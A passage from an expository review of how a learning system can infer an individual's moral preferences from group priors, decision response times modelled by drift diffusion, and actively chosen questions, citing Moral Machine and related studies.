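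The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Individuals varied far more. About 26% of respondents always split the money equally, while 17% gave the more distant person at most a fifth. The difference between these two groups alone means that country could account for at most about 36% of the variation in people's answers, even if the national averages were spread evenly from 26% to 46%. The true figure is probably a good deal smaller, because this calculation ignores all variation among the other 57% of respondents.

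A learner that knows only someone's country starts with a better guess about their moral preferences than one that knows nothing about them, but it still lacks most of what distinguishes them from other people.

### Giving the group less influence

One reply to the objection is to assume that people differ more than they seem to. With this wider prior, Carla's answers count sooner, but the estimates for everyone else become somewhat less accurate. The table shows the effect in the town, where the real variance is still 0.5.

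| Variance the learner assumes | Estimate for Carla after 8 judgments | After 24 judgments | Average squared error for the town after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.85 | 0.34 |
| No use of the group | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |

Assuming a variance of 2 raises the average error by about a third, but the learner still does much better than it would without the group. Someone who particularly wants to avoid misreading minorities might reasonably accept the larger error. The learner could also use a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve, which would move its estimates for slightly unusual people toward the group average but barely change its estimates for very unusual people.

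The learner can also estimate the variance from the data, as Kim and colleagues' model does, and so learn that members of some groups agree with each other less than members of others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention this but kept the variance fixed in their simulations.

### Using better groups

A learner could combine a person's country with other group traits, such as age, religion and education. For the Moral Machine, this would probably add little. Nearly 493,000 users answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. Awad and colleagues found that none of these had a sizable effect on any of the nine preferences they measured, and none reversed a preference. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

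Demographic effects may also differ between countries. Cappelen and colleagues predicted that educated people and city dwellers would give more to strangers, as earlier studies of Western samples had found. This held in Western Europe, the United States and Australia, but elsewhere educated city dwellers gave significantly less to strangers than others did. A learner that applied the Western effect of a degree to someone in India, for example, would move its guess in the wrong direction. Age and gender were more dependable predictors, with younger people and women more generous to strangers in almost all countries.

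A mixture model allows a group to have more than one norm. It is like the example with two types of person, except that people of the same type can differ. Suppose the learner knows that 90% of the town's residents have weights around 1 and 10% have weights around −1, with a variance of 0.1 within each type. After eight judgments that point to −1, the learner gives Carla a 76% chance of belonging to the minority and estimates her weight at −0.6. After 24 judgments, the estimate is −0.99, compared with −0.5 under the single bell curve.

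This works well for Carla because the learner's model already includes people like her. It works less well for a resident who belongs to neither camp, who can still look typical. The mixture model may make this worse. If someone's first eight answers point to a weight of 0, the mixture model estimates 0.67, while the single bell curve estimates 0.5.

The learner can also infer the camps from people's answers, without anyone labeling them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues distinguish groups defined by outside factors, such as race, religion or location, from groups that form because people have similar values. They suggest that a learner could use what it knows about people's values to work out who belongs to which group.

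People seem to do something similar. In *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, a brain-imaging study, participants gave their own position on a political issue, guessed the positions of three strangers and then saw the real ones. After eight issues, they chose which of two strangers, A or B, to side with on another issue, without being told what it was. If participants only compared each stranger with themselves, the answers of the third stranger, C, wouldn't affect this choice. But C's answers can change how the people divide into groups. B seems a likelier ally when those answers link B to the participant, and a less likely one when they place B and C in a group without the participant. The evidence suggests that people take such groups into account, even though nobody tells them the groups exist.

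Grouping Carla by her answers means that her nationality doesn't count against her, but it can still lead to a kind of stereotyping. If most people who put the old first also favour victims of high social status, the learner will expect Carla to do the same. But she might, for example, put the old first because she believes society neglects them, and give no weight to status. Her answers about age can't reveal this, so the learner will keep its mistaken guess until she answers some questions about status.

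## What the speed of a decision reveals

The time Carla takes to answer each dilemma can also be recorded, with no extra effort from her. If she saves an elderly man within a second or two, most people would assume that she feels strongly about putting the old first, but if she takes half a minute to save him, they would assume it was a close call. A learner that records only her choice can't tell these cases apart. Response time analysis, the third mechanism Kim proposed, tries to use the difference in timing.

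### How a preference takes time

Psychologists often explain the link between preference and speed with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person facing two options gathers noisy evidence about which is better. The running total, x, starts at 0. The person chooses one option if the total reaches a and the other if it reaches −a. In each short interval dt, the total changes by

dx = v dt + dW

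The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the first option, and dW is random noise, scaled here to have a variance of 1 per unit of time. The stronger the preference, the larger the drift. A more cautious person has boundaries further from zero and so needs more evidence before choosing. The model then gives the probability of choosing the first option and the average time a decision takes:

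P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When the drift is zero, the mean time is a².

The formula for P is the logistic choice rule again. If a = 1 and the drift is half the utility difference between the options, the two rules are identical, so all the earlier examples still hold. The table shows what the model adds to them, with time in arbitrary units.

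| Utility difference | Drift | Favoured option chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Raising the drift from 2 to 3 hardly changes the choices, because the person already picks the favoured option almost every time, but it cuts the mean decision time by nearly a third. A learner that sees only the choices would need roughly 150 to 280 answers to tell the two drifts apart with odds of 20 to 1, depending on which drift is the true one. A learner that also sees the decision times would need about 12 to 18.

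Decision times help much less when the options are close in value. An answer with its time provides only about 4% more evidence than the answer alone for telling a drift of 0.5 from a drift of 0. So times are most useful on easy questions, where nearly everyone gives the same answer and the choice reveals very little.

### Working back from the time

Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences*, run the drift-diffusion model backwards with Bayes' rule, as the earlier models of observers did with the logistic rule. If the learner knows the boundary and starts with a bell-shaped belief about the drift, centred on zero with variance s², the result is surprisingly simple. After the person chooses the first option at time t, the learner's belief is again bell-shaped, with

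best estimate of v = a / (t + 1/s²)

variance = 1 / (t + 1/s²)

With a = 1 and s² = 1, one answer from Carla has the following effect.

| What the learner observes | Best estimate of the drift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice only | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Her choice, at time 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Her choice, at time 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Her choice, at time 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Her choice, at time 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

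A quick answer raises the learner's estimate of how strong the preference is, but leaves that estimate quite uncertain. A slow answer lowers the estimate and makes it more precise. This is because noise can produce a quick decision at any strength of preference, whereas a very slow decision is rare unless the options are nearly equal in value.

The formula's estimates also depend heavily on the boundary. If Carla is a cautious person with a boundary of 2, every estimate in the table that uses a time doubles. Someone with a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.5 chooses the favoured option 88% of the time, just as often as someone with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1, but takes four times as long on average. A learner that mistook the cautious person for a typical one would underestimate how strongly that person felt.

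### Times on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine recorded how long each answer took, so Kim and colleagues could check whether people took longer to decide hard dilemmas. They used 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, one session of 13 answers each. They inferred each respondent's moral weights from the choices alone, then calculated the probability p that the respondent would swerve in each dilemma. They measured the model's certainty as the distance between p and 0.5. On average, respondents took longer on dilemmas where the model was less certain.

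The model learned its weights without using response times, so the correlation between those times and the difficulty it predicted is a check on the weights. If they were meaningless, we would not expect the model to predict which dilemmas respondents found difficult. But the correlation was found after the learning was over, so it doesn't show that response times would have helped the model learn. Kim and colleagues left that question to future work.

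The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. A probability near 50% can mean that the respondent was torn, or that 13 answers were too few to establish the respondent's weights. Dilemmas with many different victims on both sides may be harder to predict and take longer to look at, which would produce some of the same pattern even if nobody was torn.

Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, included response time in the model itself. A person's weights on abstract moral features determined the drift in each dilemma. They trained the model on 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents, again 13 each. In their one-page abstract, they report that it successfully predicted both choices and response times, but give no accuracy figures. They also mention "unexpected results" without describing them.

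A model that predicts response times well does not necessarily learn someone's values faster. To test whether times speed up learning, a modeller could use the eight-answer test described earlier, fitting one version of the model to the answers alone and another to the answers and their times, then comparing how well they predict each person's other five choices. Kim writes in the thesis abstract that Moral Machine data demonstrate that all three mechanisms contribute to rapid inference. Neither of the two papers from the same year reports this comparison for response times, so there is little published evidence that times speed up moral inference on these dilemmas.

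### Ranking people who all chose the same

Choices about money, some of which pit self-interest against fairness, provide better evidence. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) looked at questions that most people answered the same way and asked whether response times could rank the people who gave that answer.

One of Konovalov and Krajbich's data sets came from 30 people in Zurich who chose between a fairer and a more selfish split of money with a stranger, 120 times each. Some questions measured how much they minded being ahead of the other person, and others how much they minded being behind. Konovalov and Krajbich picked out a few questions where most people had chosen alike and kept only the people who had made the popular choice. They then correlated these people's decision times with preferences estimated from all their relevant choices. The correlation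 was 0.84 for minding being ahead (20 people) and 0.50 for minding being behind (26 people). The exact figures are uncertain with samples this small, but choices on these questions could not have ranked these people at all, because they had all chosen the same way.

How quickly people answer a single question can be enough to rank them roughly by preference. In an experiment on gambling, 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who decided faster tended to show a stronger dislike of losses across all 30 of their choices in the experiment (a correlation of 0.43).

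Konovalov and Krajbich also show that a learner can sometimes infer preferences from response times alone, without seeing the choices. The time someone takes on one question shows how strong their preference is but not its direction, which a second question can reveal. Suppose Ana and Carla each take 5 seconds to decide between saving one child and saving one elderly person, and we don't see whom they save. The next dilemma is between two children and one elderly person. This makes the decision easier for someone who favoured the child and harder for someone who favoured the elderly person. If Ana now takes 4 seconds and Carla takes 6, Ana is probably the one who favours children.

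Real times are much noisier than this, so Konovalov and Krajbich used many questions. They did best by taking the slowest 10% of a person's decisions, calculating for each the preference that would make the two options equally good, and averaging the results. In the Zurich data, these estimates correlated with those based on choices at 0.56 for how much people minded being ahead and 0.44 for how much they minded being behind. Fitting a drift-diffusion model to all the times gave correlations of 0.52 and 0.39. Discarding 90% of the data did no harm, which makes sense because a quick answer does little to narrow down the strength of a preference.

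Slow choices were also less reliable. In a second gambling experiment, 39 other people answered every question twice. Choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.40 seconds for choices they repeated. A learner that sees Carla hesitate therefore has a reason to give that answer less weight when inferring her preferences.

Uncomfortably, the time people take to decide can reveal what they want to keep private. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that in a town where nearly everyone supports one candidate, a long time in the voting booth may reveal that a voter dissents. Even if Carla keeps her answers about the old and the young to herself, the time she spends on them might reveal something.

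### Whether people use the signal

A modeller can infer a preference from how long someone takes to make each of a hundred decisions, but it's less obvious that ordinary observers do so. Gates and colleagues tested this with videos of a person choosing between two bowls of unseen items after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Their 415 participants rated how much the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points, although roughly one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum.

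In a second experiment, 478 participants had to use decision times to predict a new choice. For example, they saw someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds. The quick decision suggests that B is a long way behind A, and the slow one that C is close behind, so the person probably prefers C to B, which the choices alone don't show. On a scale where 50 meant that B and C were equally likely to be chosen and 100 meant that the predicted choice was very likely, participants gave an average of 58. When the person had instead chosen B over A and C over A, one quickly and one slowly, the average was about 65. When the choices alone settled the question, it was between 72 and 75. Participants used the times but trusted them less than the choices, as they should according to the Bayesian model.

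Those experiments had no right answer, since the participants never learned what the person on the video really liked. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, used real preferences. They first recorded 16 people choosing between ways to split points with someone else. Their model assumes that each chooser has an ideal split and likes an option less the further it is from that ideal. If someone hesitates between keeping 40% of the points and keeping 80%, their ideal is probably near 60%.

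Another 46 people then observed 12 decisions by each chooser and estimated the chooser's ideal division. Observers always saw the two options. They also saw which option was chosen for four of the choosers, how long the decision took for another four, both for another four, and neither for another four.

| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation of final estimate with the chooser's real preference | Correlation of average estimate with the observer's own preference |
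|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Times | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Choices | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Choices and times | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Observers could distinguish selfish choosers from generous ones to some extent from decision times alone. They did far better from choices alone, and adding decision times to the choices made no measurable difference. Adding the times also didn't help observers predict the choosers' decisions in four new cases.

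Bavard and colleagues say they can't rule out a ceiling effect, because twelve choices about a single preference may have taught observers nearly everything they could learn, given the noise in the choosers' behaviour. This would fit Gates and colleagues' results, because their second experiment used questions that the choices left open. Decision times probably help people most when they've seen very few choices, or choices that anyone would have made. A crash dilemma with 18 weights and a handful of answers looks like such a case, but neither study tested anything so complicated.

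The last column of the table shows that the observers' estimates resembled their own preferences most when they had the least information, as one would expect if they used their own values as a prior. Stanley and colleagues found almost no such resemblance in their dictator games, so how much people project their own values onto others seems to vary with the task.

Observers also learned less than a Bayesian learner with the same information when they saw only decision times, but they came close to it when they could see choices. Bavard and colleagues describe a cruder rule that matched the observers better, which sorts decisions into slow and fast. After a slow decision, the observer moves the estimate towards the midpoint between the two options. After a fast one with the choice hidden, the observer assumes that the chooser took the option the observer already expected, so the decision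 can only strengthen the observer's belief, even if that belief is wrong.

### Quick decisions and character

People treat the speed of a decision as a clue to character, as well as to how strongly someone prefers one option. In a study by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, 119 participants read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Participants who read that both men handed the wallet in judged Justin's character to be better than Nate's, while those who read that both men kept the money judged it to be worse.

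Critcher and colleagues explain this as a tug-of-war between good and bad motives, which is close to the idea behind the drift-diffusion model. A quick decision suggests that one side was much stronger. Their second experiment, with 553 students, tested this with a story about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if he can adopt her son. She suspects that his interest in the boy is unsavoury, and she takes either three seconds or three days to answer. When she accepted quickly rather than slowly, participants thought money had outweighed protecting her child by a wider margin, and they judged her character more harshly. When she refused quickly rather than slowly, they thought protecting him had mattered more to her and judged her character a little better, though the difference in character judgments was not quite significant.

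The effect doesn't seem to come from seeing fast deciders as impulsive. Participants rated Justin as less impulsive than Nate, and in Pamela's case the results stayed the same when Critcher and colleagues adjusted for how impulsive she seemed.

This is good evidence of how people interpret speed when somebody points it out to them, but not of whether they interpret it correctly, because Justin and Pamela are fictional. Nate may have wanted the money badly, or he may have spent the time working out whether he could trust the shop to find the owner. An agent that learned from people's moral comments about each other might therefore learn to distrust people who decide slowly, without evidence that the distrust was justified.

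### Other reasons for a slow answer

Gates and colleagues tested whether observers consider that a person may decide slowly because they are careful. In three further experiments, they described the decision-maker as either cautious or careless, which the model represents as a wide or a narrow boundary. When a cautious person and a careless person took the same time, participants correctly inferred that the cautious one had the stronger preference. The model also predicts that speed should affect these inferences more when the person is cautious, because a careless person's speed reveals less about their preference. This effect appeared in only one of the three experiments, and it was small. People seem to know that carefulness matters, but they don't adjust for it as fully as the model does.

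Caution can also vary from one judgment to the next in the same person. In *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of caution in moral decisions* (Andrejević, White and colleagues, 2022), participants judged how morally good or bad it was for somebody to share a given part of $10 with a partner. Before some judgments, they knew that they would afterwards learn how generous the partner had been to someone else. Their verdicts were much the same either way, but they took longer when they expected to learn more, by 23 milliseconds when the two kinds of trial were mixed at random and by 138 milliseconds when they came in separate blocks. A drift-diffusion model attributed the delay to wider boundaries, which indicates greater caution. A learner that read the participants' slowness as weak conviction would have been mistaken.

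Participants also took about 26 to 28 milliseconds longer to judge for each dollar less that the person shared. In the model, evidence built up more slowly when the act was bad, and participants started out leaning towards the verdict "good", either of which makes condemnation slower than praise.

Such a lean can have a large effect. Suppose Ben approves of one act and condemns another equally strongly, with a drift of 2 in each case, but starts a fifth of the way towards approval, so the approval boundary is 0.8 away and the condemnation boundary is 1.2 away, instead of 1 each. His average decision time is about 0.39 for the act he approves of and 0.56 for the one he condemns. A learner that assumes he starts in the middle would estimate drifts of about 2.5 and 1.7, and wrongly conclude that he approves of the first act more strongly than he condemns the second.

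A popular rival theory, which Koop (2013) describes in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, holds that people first respond emotionally and can then override that response by deliberating. If so, someone who takes a long time to decide to swerve may have overcome initial horror at the idea and ended up with a firm opinion, whereas the drift-diffusion model would put the same person close to indifference. *Why Moral Judgments Change* supports an explanation based on the values of the options, since its computational model predicted both the speed and the kind of response to trolley-like problems in three experiments. But people may well decide in different ways on different occasions, and we can't tell from a single response time which way somebody used.

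Some delays have nothing to do with morals. People need time to look at the victims and notice the crossing signal. If dilemmas with many victims take longer to read, a learner that ignores this will wrongly infer that people care less about the outcome when more lives are at stake. Respondents may also get faster as they get used to the website, which would make later questions in a session look easier than they were.

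Distraction is a worse problem, because slow answers have the most influence on the learner. Suppose Carla has a strong preference, with a drift of 2, but her phone rings and she doesn't answer the question until time 9. With the boundary and prior used earlier, the learner estimates a drift of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which puts her real preference six standard deviations from the estimate. Kim and colleagues removed answers that took more than 120 seconds because respondents could stop and come back later. This excludes long breaks, but a respondent who spent 40 seconds reading a message would still look deeply torn.

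The learner can correct for some of this by subtracting an estimate of reading time, comparing the time Carla takes on each answer with her usual time, and allowing for the chance that she was distracted. But each correction adds another quantity to estimate, and the learner already has little data on her. When Konovalov and Krajbich tried to estimate a separate boundary, time spent on things other than deciding, and link between preference and drift for each person, they couldn't get usable estimates for 16 of 39 people in one data set, although each had faced 216 questions.

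With only 13 answers, the learner would have to base most of these settings on data from other people, as it already does with moral weights. If Carla is more deliberate than most, the learner will at first mistake her care for indifference, and it will need more of her answers and response times to learn that she answers every question slowly.

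## Getting more from each answer

Fitting a full drift-diffusion model to Carla's answers takes a lot of data and computing. Since 2024, several research groups have used a simpler formula that calculates weights directly from choices and response times. A learner can also ask fewer questions by choosing them well, because Carla's answers to some dilemmas reveal much more than her answers to others.

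### Dividing choices by times

Code an answer as z = +1 if the person picks the first option and −1 if they pick the second. In the drift-diffusion model, people stop when their running total of evidence reaches a or −a, so the total at the moment of choice is a times z, and on average it is a times the mean choice. The total also consists of drift, which adds v per unit of time, and noise, which averages out to zero. So on average it is also v times the mean time. Setting the two equal gives

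mean choice / mean time = v / a

The earlier formulas lead to the same result, because the mean choice is 2P − 1, which equals tanh(av).

This is useful because v/a is linear in the moral weights. Suppose the boundary a is 1, being a child adds 1 to the drift, and crossing legally adds another 1. The mean choice is 0.76 if only one of these favours the first option and 0.96 if both do, so the effects on choices don't add up. The mean times are 0.76 and 0.48. Dividing mean choice by mean time gives 1 and 2, which do add up, so the learner can estimate the weights by ordinary linear regression. If it doesn't know a, its estimates are the weights divided by a, which leaves the person's priorities unchanged.

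The formula divides the mean choice by the mean time, which is different from averaging the ratios of single answers. Suppose Carla saves the elderly person in three equivalent dilemmas, after 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 units of time. Her mean choice is 1 and her mean time is 0.5, so the formula gives 2. The three separate ratios are 10, 2 and 1.1, and their average is 4.4. More data wouldn't remove the difference. With a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, the formula gives 1 in the long run, but the ratios of single answers average about 1.68 because a few very quick answers have very large ratios.

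### What a timed answer is worth

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to a bandit problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a question, sees the person's answer, and tries to find the person's favourite option within a limited amount of the person's time. The learner divides the mean choice by the mean time for each question, fits the weights by linear regression, and drops the options that look worst after each round.

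They also compared how much information answers give with and without their response times, and the table below shows the results for a = 1. Information here is the inverse of the error variance, so an answer with information of 0.5 measures the drift half as precisely as one with information of 1.

| Drift | Information from the choice alone | Information from choice and time | Untimed answers that one timed answer replaces |
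|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 34 |

These figures assume that people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly.

For their main test, Li and colleagues used data from 42 people choosing between food gambles and from groups of 31 and 39 people choosing snacks. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's real answers, then used the fitted models to simulate new ones. With the same time budget, the learner that used response times misidentified the favourite less often in all three data sets. But because the simulated answers came from the model, the test can't show how well the method works for real people whose answers don't fit it.

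Strictly, the formula applies to the time spent deciding, excluding the time spent reading the question. Using the total time instead did little harm in the simulations. However, the fitted reading times averaged only 0.37 to 0.75 seconds, so this may not hold for crash dilemmas, which take longer to read.

### Estimators that need no repeated questions

Li and colleagues' guarantee applies when the learner collects many answers to each question. Nobody wants to ask Carla the same dilemma ten times. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid this by choosing the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

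Σᵢ (tᵢgᵢ²/2 − zᵢgᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the value of v/a that the weights predict for question i. If there is only one feature, and the options in question i differ by dᵢ units of it, the solution is

weight / a = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢdᵢ²

The learner can ask a different question each time because it adds up its data before dividing. Suppose Carla chooses to save one more elderly person after 0.8 units of time, and in another dilemma chooses to save two more after 0.3. The learner multiplies each time by the square of the number of extra people saved, so the estimate is (1 + 2) / (1² × 0.8 + 2² × 0.3) = 1.5.

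Echenique and colleagues prove that with n answers, the expected squared error in the estimated drift shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The formula still holds if people start each question leaning randomly one way or the other, as long as the leanings average to zero. But a constant lean, like Ben's towards approval, would bias the estimate.

Their test used real choices and response times from a hundred people, who had each chosen about 141 times between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without them, a small gain of about half a choice per person. Each model had only two weights to estimate from 100 choices, so the choices alone already provided most of the information it needed.

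Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, wanted a method that also works for neural networks trained on large collections of answers. A simple approach would estimate the mean time for each question and look for a model r of preference strength that makes (z − r × mean time)² small. But an error in the estimated mean time would then go straight into r. They therefore use

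(z − (t − m)r₀ − rm)²

where m is the estimated mean time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the preference, perhaps from choices alone. The extra term cancels the direct effect of small errors in m and r₀, leaving only much smaller effects that depend on products of the errors.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that for a linear model, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, but only polynomially when the learner also uses response times. The table above shows why, since an untimed answer carries almost no information at high drifts. All the response times in their experiments were simulated. The most realistic experiment used about 500,000 pairs of computer-generated images, with an automatic scoring model choosing between them instead of people. They also assume that everybody shares the same preferences, apart from differences that the features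 already describe. The method could help a learner find out what people in general prefer, but the experiments provide no evidence that it helps with Carla in particular.

### Using only the order of the times

All these methods use the drift-diffusion model to estimate how much stronger a preference is when an answer is, for example, twice as fast. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of comparable answers, such as those from one person. When answers are grouped by person, Carla's habit of answering slowly doesn't matter, because the learner never compares her times with anyone else's.

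The method ranks the answers in each group from fastest to slowest. The model being trained predicts a utility difference for each answer, in favour of the option the person chose. Suppose Carla gave one quick answer and one slow one. If the model predicts a difference of 2 for the quick answer and 1 for the slow one, the ranking has a probability of

e²/(e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) = 0.49

If the model predicts the reverse, the probability is 0.22, so training pushes it towards the first prediction. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary answer with no preference, which always ranks last. Including this answer ensures that the model also learns which option Carla chose. When a group contains only one answer, the formula reduces to the logistic choice rule.

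In simulations, the method matched a model trained on choices alone while using 61% to 83% as much data. But when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on real data from 227 crowdworkers who compared language model responses, ranking by speed performed poorly. They suggest this is because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times.

The method did work on these data when comparisons were ranked by how far four annotators agreed. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the one trained on choices alone. But agreement between annotators measures how clear a question is to people in general. If Carla answers a question only once, there is no agreement among her own answers to measure, and where she disagrees with her neighbours, their agreement would be a poor guide to how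 strongly she feels.

### Times in the input of a transformer

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used response times with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network receives several answers from a new kind of person and predicts further ones without retraining. They say that a network given only choices cannot adapt correctly to people unlike those in training, even if it is expressive and has unlimited data, but their proof covers much less than that.

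It concerns a network with a single, simplified layer. This network averages choice times feature difference over the examples, multiplies the result by a number U that it learned in training, and uses the product as the log-odds of the next choice. The proof considers one feature, on which the options always differ by 1 in one direction or the other. For someone with weight θ, the average comes to tanh(θ/2). To be right about everybody, the network would need

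U × tanh(θ/2) = θ

for every θ, which no single number U can achieve.

Suppose training sets U to 3. The network then predicts that someone with a weight of 1 has an 80% chance of choosing the favoured option, when the true figure is 73%. For someone with a weight of 4 it predicts 95%, when the true figure is 98%. It correctly identifies the more likely option in both cases, and its probabilities are wrong only because it can't represent a curve.

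A person's moral weights can still be worked out from their choices alone. If p is the share of choices in which someone takes the favoured option, their weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 73% gives about 1 and 98% gives about 4. More generally, ordinary logistic regression recovers all the weights from enough choices if the questions vary the features independently. So the theorem shows a limit of one simplified network, not of what can be learned from choices.

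The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In simulations, GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, predicted 92.5% of choices by familiar kinds of people but only 69.4% by unfamiliar kinds. When it was also given response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. Sun and colleagues also used real food gambles by the 42 people in one of Li and colleagues' data sets. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

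| Examples in the input | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

A 7-point gain from 16 examples would be valuable for moral inference too, but these examples came from several participants whom the researchers grouped together as a new "type". Their method averages choices and times over people of the same type before dividing one by the other. With only one person's answers, it would have to use a separate ratio for each answer, and those ratios exaggerate preferences.

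None of these five studies tested its method on moral dilemmas. The comparisons of language model responses come closest, since the crowdworkers also judged whether responses were harmless. Response times might still help with one-sided moral dilemmas, such as a human against a cat. But even if response times gave the exact utility difference in every dilemma, 13 answers would be too few to determine 18 weights, so the learner would also benefit from better questions.

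### Choosing the next question

Active learning means choosing each question for how much its answer should teach. A common measure is expected information gain. The learner first calculates its uncertainty about the person's weights in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible sets of weights and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected gain from a question is the present H minus the average H after the answer, with each possible answer counted according to how likely the learner thinks it is.

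Suppose the learner is sure that Ana has one of two sets of weights and thinks the two are equally likely. If she puts age first, each life is worth 0.5 to her, plus 2.5 if it is a child's. If she puts numbers first, each life is worth 2.5, plus 0.5 if it is a child's. The learner is considering three dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Chance of the first option if age comes first | If numbers come first | Learner's forecast | Expected gain |
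|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child and an adult, or one adult | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| One child, or two adults | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| One man, or one woman | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Both sets of weights predict the same choice in the dilemma with the extra child, so Ana's answer can't distinguish them. They predict different choices in the dilemma with one child against two adults. Whichever she chooses there, the learner assigns 88% probability to one set, and its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

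A learner shouldn't simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It can't predict Ana's answer to either of the last two dilemmas better than a coin toss. In the dilemma with the child, this is because it doesn't know her values. In the one with the man and the woman, both sets of weights imply that she has no preference, so her answer wouldn't help the learner choose between them. The expected gain can also be written as the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her weights. This subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from her having no preference.

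The expected gain also depends on the learner's prior. If the learner already thinks there is a 90% chance that Ana puts age first, because most of her town does, the expected gain from the same question falls from 0.47 bits to 0.19. So a learner that expects people to be typical has less reason to ask the question that would identify someone who isn't.

The same calculation could guide requests for feedback. When Wojtowicz and colleagues ask people to correct statements about their values, they choose the dimensions on which the two options differ most. The learner may have little left to learn about some of those dimensions.

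### When chosen questions are no better than random ones

Researchers have used active learning to study what people consider fair and how they would allocate healthcare. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) asked whether it works when people's moral preferences don't fit the method's assumptions. They simulated people whose utility depended on 3 to 15 features, asked each up to 50 questions, and tested how well the learner predicted 1,000 further choices.

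They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. A Bayesian version chooses questions by information gain. A simpler version asks the question on which its current best model comes closest to a tie. In Ana's case, the simpler version could well ask about the man and the woman.

Both versions beat random questions while preferences stayed fixed and the learner had the right kind of model. Keswani and colleagues then had the simulated people change their weights partway through. Some began to consider only one feature, others began to consider more, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian version usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions often did as badly as random questions or worse, because the answers from before the change had led them to choose questions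 about distinctions that no longer mattered.

They found a similar pattern when the learner had the wrong model. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, some gave weight to combinations of features, and some used features that the learner didn't know about. Active learning kept an advantage only when the mismatch was small. This makes sense because a learner can only choose questions that separate the possibilities in its model. If the model leaves out whether a patient has young children, the learner can't discover that Ana cares about this by asking about age and waiting time, however well it chooses the questions.

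The results for inconsistent answers depended on the source of the inconsistency. When noise affected only the final comparison, so that people were least consistent on near-ties, the Bayesian version still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, both versions did about as well as random questions at almost every level of noise. The logistic choice rule describes only the first kind of inconsistency, so a learner that relies on it may do poorly with people who show the second.

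These simulations don't measure how often real people behave in each way. But they do show that active learning doesn't always help, particularly when there are many features and few questions, which is the case of most interest here.

### Hard questions get less reliable answers

The main risk is that the questions that are most informative in theory are often the ones people find hardest. To learn how Ana weighs age against numbers, a learner has to ask about cases where the two conflict. In a kidney-allocation study that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants departed from their usual answer to certain repeated questions 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the question difficult.

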